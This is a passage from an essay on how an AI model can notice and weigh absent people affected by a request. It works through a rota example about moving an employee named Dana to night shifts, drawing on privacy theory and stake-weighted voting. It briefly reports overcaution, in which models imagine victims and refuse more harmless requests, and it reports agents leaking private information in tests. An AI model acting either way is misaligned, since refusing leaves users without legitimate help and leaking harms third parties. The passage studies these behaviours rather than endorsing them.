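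Invented people are harder to measure, but the errors made by the Skin-in-the-Game method suggest why models invent them. Human annotators classed 31% of its errors on MMLU Moral Scenarios as excessive pessimism and 28% as unsupported assumption. These are shares of wrong moral judgements, so they don't measure how often models invent people, but inventing someone is one way to make such a mistake. In one example, a veteran who lost both legs in Iraq parks in a disabled space. The model condemned this because it might deprive someone who genuinely needed the space.

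An assistant can become less useful if it imagines affected people who don't exist. The landlord may have to explain that there is no lodger, and a model that imagines victims may refuse harmless requests. With Cooper and Velásquez's prompt, GPT-5.4-nano refused 23.6% of safe requests that looked dangerous, up from 13.6%. The other three models showed no significant change. The prompt also asked about consequences and uncertainty, so listing people may not have caused the increase.

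Missing someone is usually a worse error than inventing someone, because the user can correct an invented person but may never notice that someone is missing. Still, the assistant can give each possible person a probability instead of deciding outright whether they exist. Listing the lodger as a one-in-twenty possibility is not a mistake if about one such tenancy in twenty has a lodger.

### When to stop looking

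The search for affected people could go on for a very long time. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that helps a doctor take notes. Its use affects patients, their families, insurers and hospital administrators, among others. The paper concludes that no set formula determines whom to prioritise, but suggests considering who is most likely to be harmed and who had little say in the design. For *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, GPT-4 initially generated so many stakeholder roles that the developers kept only four for each domain.

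*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) describes a more systematic method. A model takes the role of each stakeholder on the list and proposes others, and the program merges any that are nearly the same. It stops when no new stakeholders appear or after a fixed number of rounds. This is a good way to find people nobody had thought of, but within that limit the process continues even when the only new stakeholders are trivial. Running many rounds for every email would also be slow.

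For everyday requests, a better rule is to stop when nobody left to consider is likely to matter enough. Let $n$ be the number of people in a possible group, $p$ the probability that the request affects each of them, and $s$ how much each would then have at stake. The assistant can leave the group out if

$$n \times p \times s < c$$

where $c$ is the cost of considering them, including the user's time and attention. The assistant shouldn't stop at the first group that falls below $c$, because a less likely group may have much more at stake. It should stop when it can't think of any group that would exceed $c$.

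The street party can serve as a test, with a five-minute delay as one unit and $c$ set at 20. If 300 drivers each lose five minutes, they have 300 units at stake and belong on the list, though a single driver would not. The closure might also delay an ambulance, and someone could die as a result. Suppose the chance of this is 1 in 50,000 and the person would otherwise have lived another 40 years, or about 4.2 million five-minute periods. The expected loss is 84 units, so this person also belongs on the list, although a rule based on likelihood alone would leave them off.

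The result depends heavily on a guess. If the chance were 1 in 500,000, the product would be 8.4 and the rule would exclude the patient. Few people could say which figure is closer to the truth. When a harm is grave and irreversible, the assistant should therefore use the higher end of the plausible range, especially if considering the harm adds only a sentence to the response.

The opposite danger is that a terrible enough outcome will pass any threshold, however far-fetched it is. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*. For example, the party might keep awake a surgeon who then makes a fatal mistake, but it might just as easily keep a tired driver off the road. The assistant should count only the difference that the request makes to the risk, and it should have some reason to think that difference is real. It has such a reason in the case of ambulances,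 which use ordinary streets and can be delayed when one is closed, but it has no comparable reason in the case of the surgeon.

The rule can't rank people the assistant hasn't thought of. Asking "who else would this affect?" once can turn up more candidates before the assistant uses the rule to decide which of them to keep.

### Reading the rota note

The manager's request names Dana, and a colleague will presumably have to cover her old shifts. Her father may be affected too, given the note about her leaving "for her dad". He may depend on her in the evening, or he may only give her a lift home. The word "for" makes it slightly more likely that she does something for him, but people also write notes like this about lifts.

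The rest of the rota could help, since a note that appears every weekday would suggest a regular commitment and a single one might refer to one appointment. The hours of the night shift matter too. If it starts at ten, Dana might still be free in the evening, and her father would be affected only if he needs someone overnight.

The assistant can decide whether he belongs on the list without settling the question. Suppose that, on a new scale where $c$ is 1, he would lose 20 units if he depends on her and the move took her away, but almost nothing if he only drives her home. He then belongs on the list if the chance of the first case is at least 5%, and the note makes that chance much higher.

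The entry should make the uncertainty clear, as in "Dana's father, who may rely on her in the evenings, according to one note on the rota". It shouldn't call Dana a carer or her father ill, since the note supports neither claim.

The assistant can stop there. If her father does need company, a neighbour might have to sit with him instead. But if there is a 40% chance that he needs it, a 10% chance that a neighbour would then step in, and the neighbour would lose 2 units by doing so, the neighbour's expected loss is only 0.08 units.

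## Working out what an absent person would want

Once an assistant has noticed that a request will affect Dana and perhaps her father, it has to judge what each of them would want. Everything it knows about them comes from the manager, who needs someone on the night shift and would find it convenient if Dana didn't mind. Even an honest account leaves out whatever the manager never noticed or didn't think worth mentioning.

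### Relying on the user's account

*TrustMI* calls this category of request "third-party stakes". In one of its examples, a user wants a letter about a disputed deposit, based on the user's own account of the property's condition. In another, a parent wants a note to a child's teacher, and the assistant has only the parent's account of what happens in class, which the teacher might describe very differently.

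The dataset pairs two replies to each request. Both do what the user asked, but only one relies on a claim that the assistant can't check. For example, a mentor at a community garden wants a reference letter for a young man applying for a forestry grant, and says the man is a natural leader who handled the seed funding honestly. One reply offers to emphasise his leadership and integrity, while the other offers to focus on his gardening skills and his experience of managing the funding. The two kinds of reply average 165 and 174 words. A model was instructed to write both kinds, so they show that an assistant can help without relying on the user's claim, but not how often assistants do so.

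The difference is one of degree, since even the more cautious letter takes the mentor's word that the young man managed the money. Caution also doesn't always help the absent person. A weaker letter may be fairer to the funder and the other applicants, but the young man could lose his grant because of it. By declining to rely on a claim, the assistant avoids repeating something that may be false, but it doesn't learn what anyone wants.

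Some parts of a one-sided account are more reliable than others. The manager's rota is a record that probably predates this request. "Dana told me she can do evenings" reports something Dana could confirm or deny. "Dana's easy-going, she'll be fine" is a prediction about her feelings by someone who benefits if it is true. Statements against the user's interest deserve more trust, because a manager who admits that nights will be hard for Dana has little reason to make it up.

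Even people who know each other well have to guess what the other wants. *ASIDE* (2026), a paper on conflict within couples, explains that each partner has first-hand access only to their own experience. Two partners can experience the same exchange very differently while each believes they understood the other. Thinking it over calmly may help them feel better, but it can't supply the other person's account.

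When models don't know what an absent person meant, they often make up an explanation. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested three models from early 2025 on 24 ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who had turned cold in two meetings. Only 9 of the 72 replies left the meaning uncertain. All 18 replies about workplaces gave advice that assumed one interpretation.

The study was small, one author did the coding, and the standard was strict. When a user wondered whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it, one model suggested a direct but gentle conversation, and the study counted this as settling the question too early. But a conversation is a good way to find out what the friend is thinking, so the figures probably overstate how often the advice was bad.

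In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found more caution at first. They gave eight models 604 ambiguous episodes and asked for several plausible explanations of each, which may be why fewer than 5% of the explanations expressed high certainty. A scripted user then asked about the same episode three more times without adding any facts, and the models became more certain. They were also more certain than when asked the same final question without the earlier conversation. An assistant should therefore check whether its confidence about Dana comes from new information or only from the manager's repeated questions.

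An assistant can draw on four sources that are better than an imagined account of what the absent person wants: interests that nearly everyone has, interests that come with the person's role, what documents show about the person, and answers to direct questions put to the user or the absent person.

### Interests that nearly everyone has

Nearly everyone wants to be safe, to keep their livelihood, to have some privacy and not to be deceived. An assistant can presume these interests without knowing anything about the person, so it doesn't have to rely on the user's account. This is especially useful with someone like the applicant for a flat, whom the assistant may know only as a name. It can safely assume that the applicant doesn't want the landlord to read false claims about them.

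People sometimes accept being lied to or put at risk. The guest of honour at a surprise party may be glad that friends lied about the evening's plans, and a stunt performer accepts risks that most people would refuse. But they have usually shown in some way that they accept the lie or the risk, and a user who says "she won't mind" hasn't given consent on her behalf.

The bigger problem is that shared interests often don't show which of two reasonable options is better. Dana would be told the truth and stay employed under either the manager's immediate move or the version with two weeks' notice. The interests can also conflict. Night work might help Dana's livelihood by paying more but leave her father alone at a time when he isn't safe.

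### Interests that come with a role

Knowing an absent person's role narrows down what they are likely to want. Tenants generally want their deposits back, and someone who receives a complaint wants to know exactly what they are supposed to have done. People who work shifts want to know their hours in advance so they can arrange the rest of their lives around them. That interest comes from the job, so an assistant can presume it without knowing anything about Dana's personality.

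A role is a poor guide when its holder is unusual or has a second role that matters more. Employees might generally prefer day shifts, but one who is also a student with morning lectures might not. A model can also easily go from relying on someone's role to relying on their demographic group, which has a much weaker link to the decision. If Dana's surname on the rota were common in one ethnic group, a model might assume without good evidence that she feels a strong duty to her father, or that a large family shares his care.

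Models are poor at predicting individuals from their demographics. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four models to answer survey questions as particular people, based on details such as age, sex and education. They used one survey of American attitudes and another of values in 63 countries. For comparison, they built simple statistical predictors, including a table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. No model beat the best of these predictors on either survey, and on the international survey the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

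The models also exaggerated how well group membership predicts people's opinions. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

*Mind the Gaps* (2026) draws on earlier research to describe two ways models misrepresent groups. In *misportrayal*, a model gives outsiders' views of a group instead of what its members say about themselves. In *flattening*, it treats the members as if they were all alike. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found signs of flattening when five models wrote self-descriptions for imaginary people. The descriptions of Middle Eastern and Hispanic people varied less in meaning than those of other ethnic groups, and used more of the words that distinguish a group from others.

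Not all the evidence points to exaggeration. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error. This seems to contradict Chen, Zhu and Zheng, although the studies used different prompts and measures. In both studies, demographic details didn't reliably bring the answers closer to the truth, which is the finding that matters for Dana. Both concern opinions in surveys, so the size of the errors may differ when a model guesses what someone needs from a rota. An assistant that knows nothing else about a person should still infer only what their role suggests.

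### Traces in documents

Documents can reveal something about the individual. From the note on the rota, an assistant can learn that Dana leaves at five for her father, which it couldn't have inferred from generalisations about employees. But a document may be out of date, and the user chooses what to paste in. *TrustMI* puts such material in a separate category because an assistant can't detect what a user has left out or misremembered.

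More documents might help with this, and several research groups have tested a similar idea by building *digital twins*, models that imitate a real person using information about them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves. These people and their twins answered the same questions in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. The researchers scored each twin by how close its answers came to the person's, with 1 as a perfect match.

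| What the model knew about the person | Closeness of answers | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers, including demographics | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The extra answers made the twins slightly better at ranking people, for instance by how much control they felt over their lives, but brought the twins' answers hardly any closer to what each person said. Changing the underlying model didn't help much either. The twins were also less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education, a group that may include many of the tenants and shift workers users write about.

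An earlier study by Park and colleagues, which built twins from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, looks more encouraging. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that these twins matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Twins with only demographic information reached about 70%. Peng and colleagues point out that the interview data are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the survey. If an interviewer already asked someone about their politics, a model can answer later questions about politics without any special insight into the person.

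Ordinary writing seems to help even less than interviews. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four older models read people's Facebook posts and fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. Reading the posts didn't consistently make the models' answers more accurate, and longer samples didn't reliably reduce the error. The models did worst with people whose scores were extreme, often placing them near the middle. GPT-4 could express a personality fairly consistently when given the person's scores, so its main difficulty was inferring the personality from the posts.

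A wrong account of what someone wants can still be convincing. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) used long-term personal data to imitate a real person's replies. Strangers chose the best imitations at least as often as the real replies, but people who knew the person chose the real ones most often. With only five strangers and seven acquaintances, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a manager who hardly knows Dana might accept an invented account of her wishes because it sounds like something an employee would say.

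Together, these studies suggest that a document helps most when it addresses the question at hand. For scheduling Dana's shifts, one line saying "Dana can't work after 8" would help more than a year of her emails about stock deliveries.

### Imagining and asking

Imagining yourself in someone else's place, a common way of trying to understand them, may not make your judgments more accurate. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments in which participants read emotions from faces, tried to spot fake smiles and lies, or predicted the preferences of strangers and partners. Participants told to take the other person's perspective were not consistently more accurate, although about two thirds of people in a separate survey expected them to be. Taking the other person's perspective made participants rely less on their own views, but what they relied on instead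 was no more accurate.

The final experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, and a control group used whatever strategy they liked.

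| Strategy | Exactly right, out of 20 | Own estimate of number right |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Asking about half the statements | 6.35 to 7.43 | 13.53 to 14.45 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Asking clearly helped, while imagining may have done some harm. The difference between 3.95 and 4.90 was not statistically significant, but the guesses of those who imagined were, on average, significantly further from the partner's real answer. Every group greatly overestimated how well it had done. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a later review, also concludes that getting someone's perspective directly is the most widely effective method.

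The test favoured asking, because participants asked about the statements they would later have to predict. The statements were also unrelated to each other, so learning a partner's view of one revealed little about the rest. An assistant that can ask only one question about Dana should therefore ask about whatever matters most to the decision.

The couples had been together for ten years on average, yet the control group got only about a quarter of the answers exactly right. A manager probably knows Dana less well than that, so an assistant shouldn't treat the manager's guess about her wishes, or its own, as knowledge. Imagining itself in Dana's place, as the Skin-in-the-Game method suggests, may remind a model to consider her evenings, but it can't show the model what she does with them.

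Asking can fail too. The user may not know the answer or may have a reason to distort it. Dana, afraid of losing shifts, may tell her manager that nights are fine. Small children and some people with dementia can't answer for themselves, and nobody can ask several hundred drivers about a street party. Asking can also reveal something the absent person wanted to keep private.

### Learning about someone who has not agreed

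Representing Dana better conflicts with respecting her privacy, because the assistant would have to learn more about her and she hasn't agreed to that. Someone could also use that knowledge against her. For example, a manager who learns how much she needs the job may offer her worse terms.

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, offers a way to judge such cases. On this view, privacy doesn't require people to keep information secret. It requires information to move according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. To judge a flow of information, one has to consider:

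- who the information is about, who sends it and who receives it
- what type of information it is
- the terms on which it passes between them, such as in confidence.

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) explains that the theory of contextual integrity includes norms about what is appropriate to reveal and norms of distribution, which cover where the information may go next. It is appropriate for a patient to tell a doctor about a health problem, but the doctor has no similar claim to know the patient's salary.

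Suppose the assistant can search the manager's mailbox, which holds the following messages, invented for this example. Under the theory, the manager's ability to open the mailbox doesn't by itself make all of it available.

| Message in the mailbox | Possible use | Does the use fit the original setting? |
|---|---|---|
| Dana asks the manager to let her leave at 5 because her father can't be alone | Reminding the manager that nights may clash with this | Yes: the people and the purpose are the same |
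| The same message | Explaining the shift change in an email to the whole team | No: Dana told only her manager |
| Human resources reports the reason for Dana's sick leave | Judging whether she could cope with nights | Doubtful: it depends on why the manager received it |
| A colleague gossips about Dana's debts | Guessing that she would welcome night pay | No: Dana never shared this with the manager for any purpose |

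The same reasoning applies to what an assistant remembers from other conversations. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that learns about a user's health while giving medical advice, then uses that information in an email to a colleague. If Dana used the same assistant as her manager to ask about caring for her father, the assistant should not bring anything she wrote there into her manager's conversation, even if it would help her case.

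Current agents don't follow such norms reliably. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, gave 15 agents everyday tasks in a simulated workspace with a calendar, messages and other apps. Each task had items the agent should share and others it should leave out. On average, the agents leaked an item they should have left out in 67.9% of the 117 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%. The researchers had searched for scenarios that cause leaks, so these rates help compare agents but don't show how often leaks happen in normal use. Three simple countermeasures each reduced leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points among the runs where agents attempted the task, and the agents also completed more of the work.

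A further difficulty is that anything Dana told her manager about her father was his information as well as hers. Researchers use the term *interdependent privacy* for cases where one person's privacy depends on what others choose to share. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 97 short scenarios of this kind. Six of the models recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people, but the right answer was always yes, so a model could have scored well by agreeing every time. Naming the other people involved was harder, and seven of the eight models scored below 74%. The models were fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

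Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity can't settle every case. It holds that there are "no arenas of life not governed by norms of information flow", but *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), which defends the theory, accepts that for some particular flows, no norm settles whether they are appropriate. Searching a mailbox to work out what an employee would want may be one of them, because until recently nobody had an assistant that could do it in seconds. Asking whether Dana would object doesn't solve the problem, because it requires another guess about what she thinks.

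The evidence on prediction makes the conflict less severe. If hundreds of personal answers barely improve a model's guesses, an assistant gains little by reading everything Dana has sent. It can use only what the user supplied for the task, or what Dana shared with the user for a closely related purpose. When that isn't enough, asking a narrow question usually reveals less about her than a search would, and is more likely to produce the needed fact.

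### What Dana and her father would want

The assistant can presume that Dana wants a truthful message, steady pay and some control over who hears about her family. Because she works shifts, she presumably also wants enough notice to rearrange her commitments. Her father presumably wants to be safe and wouldn't want his daughter's workplace discussing his health. None of these presumptions depends on the manager's opinion of Dana.

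It is a guess that Dana would rather not work nights. Even if she does look after her father, she might welcome the change, perhaps because her brother can stay overnight and she could take her father to appointments during the day. Her father's wishes are even harder to guess. He may want her company, or he may hate being the reason she turns down better-paid work.

The assistant could settle a lot by asking the manager, "Has Dana mentioned anything that would clash with the night shift?" The manager can answer from what they have heard, which is more reliable than predicting how Dana will feel. The question also covers commitments unrelated to her father and avoids anyone's medical details. Asking "Is Dana her father's carer?" would be more intrusive and less useful, since a carer may still be free at night.

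How much the answer settles depends on what it is. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a serious clash. If there is one, suppose the manager would mention it half the time, because Dana may not have told the manager or the manager may prefer not to bring it up. If there isn't one, suppose the manager would mistakenly report one 5% of the time. If the manager mentions a clash, the chance that it is real is

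$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.5}{0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.05} \approx 0.87$$

If the manager says that Dana hasn't mentioned anything, the chance of a clash falls only to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.5}{0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.95} \approx 0.26$$

The numbers are invented, but the imbalance between them is realistic. A manager who reports a clash gives the assistant good evidence that works somewhat against the manager's own plan. If the manager has heard nothing, there is still roughly a one-in-four chance that the night shift would cause Dana serious trouble, and only Dana can rule that out.

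## Weighting the people affected by what each has at stake

Once an assistant knows whom a request affects and roughly what they would want, it may find that different options suit different people. The manager wants to move Dana to nights on Monday, but Dana would prefer two weeks' notice. Counting everyone equally would give someone who would be slightly annoyed as much weight as someone who would lose a job.

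In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose a different rule: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." By stakes they mean much more than money, but feeling strongly about an issue doesn't by itself give someone a large stake. The rule gives people equal votes when their stakes are about equal, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey think is roughly true of national elections.

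Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, illustrate the rule's appeal with three people who vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three fail, so everyone loses the vote they care about most. If votes count in proportion to stakes, all three pass.

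Equal votes can still work well if people's stakes even out over many decisions. Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) defends "one person, one vote" in general elections for this reason, but doubts that the argument works for a body with a narrow job, such as a school board. A conversation about one night shift is narrower still, and nothing ensures that the next decision will go Dana's way.

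Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that their principle shows people equal respect, gives them more control over their own lives and leads to better decisions. The first two arguments apply best when people use their power themselves, and Dana can't do that in her manager's conversation. For people who can't take part, such as small children, Brighouse and Fleurbaey want a trustee to represent their interests in proportion to their stakes. But they hold that people should represent themselves whenever possible. An assistant that weighs Dana's stake is therefore a poor substitute for asking her, and the main argument for having it weigh her stake is that this leads to better decisions.

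### Why the larger total gain wins

Let $s_i$ be the stake of person $i$, and $n$ the number of people affected. Each person's weight is their share of the total stake:

$$w_i = \frac{s_i}{s_1 + \dots + s_n}$$

Suppose there are two options, everyone supports the one that is better for them, and the stakes are on a common scale. Each option's score is the sum of its supporters' weights. All the weights have the same denominator, so the option whose supporters have more at stake wins. Their stake is what they gain if their option wins, and the other side's stake is what the other side loses. The winner is therefore the option with the larger total gain. In symbols, if $u_i$ is how well off person $i$ would be, then A wins exactly when

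$$\sum_i \big(u_i(A) - u_i(B)\big) > 0$$

Each vote in this calculation records only which option a person supports, because the weight already includes how much they have at stake. Multiplying the weight by the strength of the person's preference as well would count the stake twice and give too much influence to a few people with large stakes.

For example, suppose a street party would benefit the resident by 60 units and harm each of 300 drivers by one unit. The drivers have more at stake in total, by 300 to 60. But if the designer multiplies each stake by itself, the resident scores 3,600 and the drivers together still score 300, so the party goes ahead. The designer can count weighted votes or add up unweighted strengths, but shouldn't combine the two.

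With three or more options, Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes separately for each pair. Someone might care a lot about the choice between A and B but hardly at all about the choice between B and C, so a single medium stake would be too low for the first choice and too high for the second. Under ordinary majority voting, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A. Their weighted votes can't produce this kind of cycle, because each result reflects the options' total scores.

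Their theorem also allows extra priority for people who are badly off. It applies a function $f$ to each person's level of wellbeing before taking the difference, and $f$ rises more slowly as people become better off. If $f$ is the square root, a fall from 16 to 9 counts as much as a fall from 100 to 81, although the first person loses 7 points and the second 19.

Angell and Huseby object that this builds one theory of justice into the weights, when people disagree about justice and should settle the matter together. The objection is serious for assistants, since a developer would choose $f$ for millions of people. But leaving $f$ out also builds in a view about justice, namely that a point matters equally whoever loses it.

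### The night shift with everyone noticed

Suppose the assistant has noticed everyone with a stake in the manager's request. The colleague who takes over Dana's old shifts is assumed to have none, because the change would be equally welcome or unwelcome under either option. On a new scale, the remaining stakes are:

| Person | Better option | Stake | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | A: move on Monday | 40 | 0.40 |
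| Dana | B: two weeks' notice and a question | 35 | 0.35 |
| Dana's father | B | 25 | 0.25 |

Dana's father would lose 50 points under option A if he depends on her in the evenings. The chance that he does is 0.5, so his expected stake is 25. Option B wins 60 to 40.

These points are assumed rather than measured, but they show which uncertainties matter. If $p$ is the chance that the father depends on Dana, B scores higher when $35 + 50p > 40$, or when $p$ is above 10%. A reasonable chance that he depends on her is therefore enough to favor B, just as it was enough to list him.

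Dana's 35 points also hide some uncertainty. Brighouse and Fleurbaey explain that people still have to vote after someone has measured their stakes, because a stake shows how much a person has to gain or lose but not which option they favour. Dana has no vote, so the assistant has to estimate both. There might be an 80% chance that she would be 50 points better off under B, and a 20% chance that she would be 25 points better off under A because she needs the night pay immediately. Her net stake in B is then

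$$0.8 \times 50 - 0.2 \times 25 = 35$$

If the assistant added the two parts, it would give B 45 points, including 5 that belong to A.

The calculation counts a point equally whoever gains or loses it, as an impartial weigher would. A considerate agent that multiplies outsiders' interests by $\lambda$ would compare 40 with $60\lambda$ and favour B only if $\lambda$ were above two thirds. Stake-proportional weighting determines how much Dana counts relative to her father, but a developer may still want the assistant to give its user extra weight.

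### Comparing one person's stake with another's

Option B wins only if Dana's points are worth as much as the manager's. If the manager's points were worth twice as much, A would win by 80 to 60. Nobody could tell from the manager's choices whether they are, because doubling all of a person's points doesn't change their order of preference. The comparison has to rely on a standard that applies to both people.

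According to Angell and Huseby, measuring a person's stake in a decision requires knowing how many of their interests it affects, how important each interest is to them, and how much the decision affects each one. It also requires the same information about everyone else involved. Brighouse and Fleurbaey add that deciding what counts as an interest requires a general theory of justice.

The same sum of money can matter much more to one person than to another, so using money as a common scale can mislead. An extra £200 in overtime might be a minor cost to the business, while Dana might not be able to afford £200 for someone to sit with her father. Angell and Huseby make a similar point by comparing a billionaire who has a large investment with a small group of poor people who could lose a site important to their way of life. The group may have more at stake even if the site is worth little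 money.

Goodin warns that people asked how much they have at stake would exaggerate to gain more influence, so someone else should assess their stakes. In the manager's conversation, only the manager can exaggerate. If the manager writes that an empty shift on Monday would be a catastrophe, the assistant should find out what would actually happen, because a ward without a nurse is much worse than a supervisor having to stay late.

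The estimates don't always need to be precise. The manager's stake would have to be 50% larger, at 60 points, before A equaled B. But if the totals were 51 and 49, the assistant would have no good reason to prefer either option.

### Which losses count

So far, every loss has counted. But suppose a roofer's assistant writes an honest bid that wins a school contract from a rival firm, and the rival's owner loses 70 points. If the roofer had instead won the contract by falsely claiming in a review that the rival's roofs leak, the owner would have lost the same 70 points, but would have a complaint only in this second case.

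John Stuart Mill explains the difference in *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that people must not injure certain interests of others which, by law or tacit understanding, "ought to be considered as rights". People who lose a fair competition have no right to be spared the loss, in his view, and society should intervene only when the winner used means such as fraud or force. The rival's owner therefore has a large stake in both cases but a claim only in the second.

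The size of a person's stake doesn't show whether they have a claim, so an assistant seems to need an account of which interests are legitimate before it weighs them. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* makes the related criticism that arguments for global democracy don't specify clearly enough what is wrong with being affected by a decision.

Some interests seem illegitimate however strong they are. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, discusses "nosy" preferences, such as a religious fundamentalist's distress at the thought that neighbours may be in gay relationships. Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable version of the principle will exclude offensive interests, including interests in harming others. Without this exclusion, five colleagues who dislike Dana and would each get 5 points of pleasure from her difficulties could make option A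 win by 65 to 60.

One reply is that every loss should count, and that competition is justified by its benefits. When the better bid wins, the profit from the contract moves from one firm to the other, so the gain and loss may roughly cancel out. The school also gets a better or cheaper roof, and both firms have a reason to improve. A false review moves the same profit but may leave the school with a worse roof, and it makes other reviews less trustworthy. We can therefore favour honest bids and condemn false reviews by adding up the gains and losses, without first listing what claims people have. Mill's own defence of competition is similar, since he thinks letting people compete serves the general interest despite the losses.

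This reply works better for the practice of competition than for a single bid. A rival close to bankruptcy might lose more from one contract than the roofer and the school would gain, and an assistant can't estimate the long-term benefits of competition for every bid. It needs a rule in advance, such as leaving out losses from fair competition, even if the rule is justified because it does more good than harm overall. The reply also does little to address the case of the five spiteful colleagues, whose pleasure would still count unless its wider effects happened to outweigh it.

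The choice of rule matters for the night shift too. A manager could argue that Dana's father is her responsibility and has no claim on her employer. Without his 25 points, A would win. One could also argue that he should count because the manager's decision would predictably put him at risk, and his interest in being safe is as basic as any. People who accept the principle of proportionality and every number in the table can still disagree about Dana's shift if they disagree about whether his loss counts.

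### How the choice of options changes who is affected

Another difficulty, which the political theorist Robert Goodin identified in 2007, is that who is affected depends on which options are under consideration. In Lagerspetz's version, the choice is between a project and doing nothing. One decision would change only person A's situation, and the other only person B's. If only people whose situation actually changes should have a say, nobody can tell who should take part until the decision has been made.

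Measuring stakes by comparing the options solves this version of the problem, because the choice affects both people. But it doesn't settle which options to compare. If the manager asks whether to move Dana to nights on Monday or Tuesday, Dana has almost nothing at stake in that choice, however badly nights would suit her. If the assistant also considers moving another employee, Sam, he has a stake too. A user who chooses the options can therefore reduce an absent person's weight almost to zero without saying anything false.

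*Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) proposes including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. This covers nearly everybody, since someone could always spend the same money or time on something else. Lagerspetz quotes Goodin's conclusion that democracies should in principle give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

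Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, distinguishes a normative ideal from a practical method of making decisions. An ideal that nobody could apply directly can still help people judge which practical rules are better. Lagerspetz doubts that this rescues Goodin's version, because it gives no measure of how close a practical arrangement comes to the ideal, so it doesn't follow that if the whole world can't vote on something, a country should decide it rather than a town.

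Weighting people by their stakes removes one part of the problem, Lagerspetz's worry that a million unaffected people could outvote a thousand affected ones. Under proportional weighting, the million would have no weight, so including them would do no harm.

The assistant still has to decide which options to consider. A workable rule is to include any realistic way of achieving the user's purpose. The manager presumably wants someone reliable on the night shift, so the comparison should include giving notice, asking for volunteers and moving Sam. It needn't include closing the business at night or giving the wages to charity. The rule takes some judgement, since the user's purpose can be read broadly or narrowly, but it means that whose interests matter doesn't depend on how the request is worded.

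### Decisions that belong to the user

Some decisions seem to be the user's alone, whatever other people have at stake. Suppose a user wants help writing to a fiancé to break off their engagement, which would leave the user 50 points better off and the fiancé 70 points worse off. A vote weighted by stakes would go against ending the engagement.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that individual rights fit their principle, because rights typically protect matters in which only one person has a stake, such as what to think or where to live. They accept that society may limit a person's freedom when a decision affects others. Their argument doesn't explain why the user should still be free to leave the fiancé, who has a large stake in the decision. Mill more cautiously reserves for the individual the part of life in which "it is chiefly the individual that is interested", which allows that others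 may have some interest in it too.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey could also count people's interest in running their own lives, which they call an agency interest. If being free to leave is worth another 100 points to the user, the total clearly favors the letter. But someone could choose the 100 points just to get the right answer. Goodin takes a more straightforward approach, treating the limits on what people may decide by voting as a separate principle that protects a private sphere from even the most democratic majority. *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024) includes a similar argument that being affected can't by itself settle who should decide, since democracy serves several values, including equality, self-determination and respect for rights.

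The assistant can still weigh other people's stakes in how the user carries out a private decision. The fiancé has no claim to a wedding, but does have an interest in an honest letter and perhaps a claim to half of the venue deposit. The manager's case is different because employing someone is not a private matter in the way that marrying someone is, so Dana's stake still matters even though the manager has authority over the rota.

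### An early version for learning agents

Researchers tried building a similar calculation into agents before chat assistants became common. In *Be Considerate* (2021; conference version 2022), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. They worried that an agent with an incomplete goal might achieve it in a way that harms others, so they added other people's expected wellbeing to its reward.

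At the end of its task, the agent receives

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

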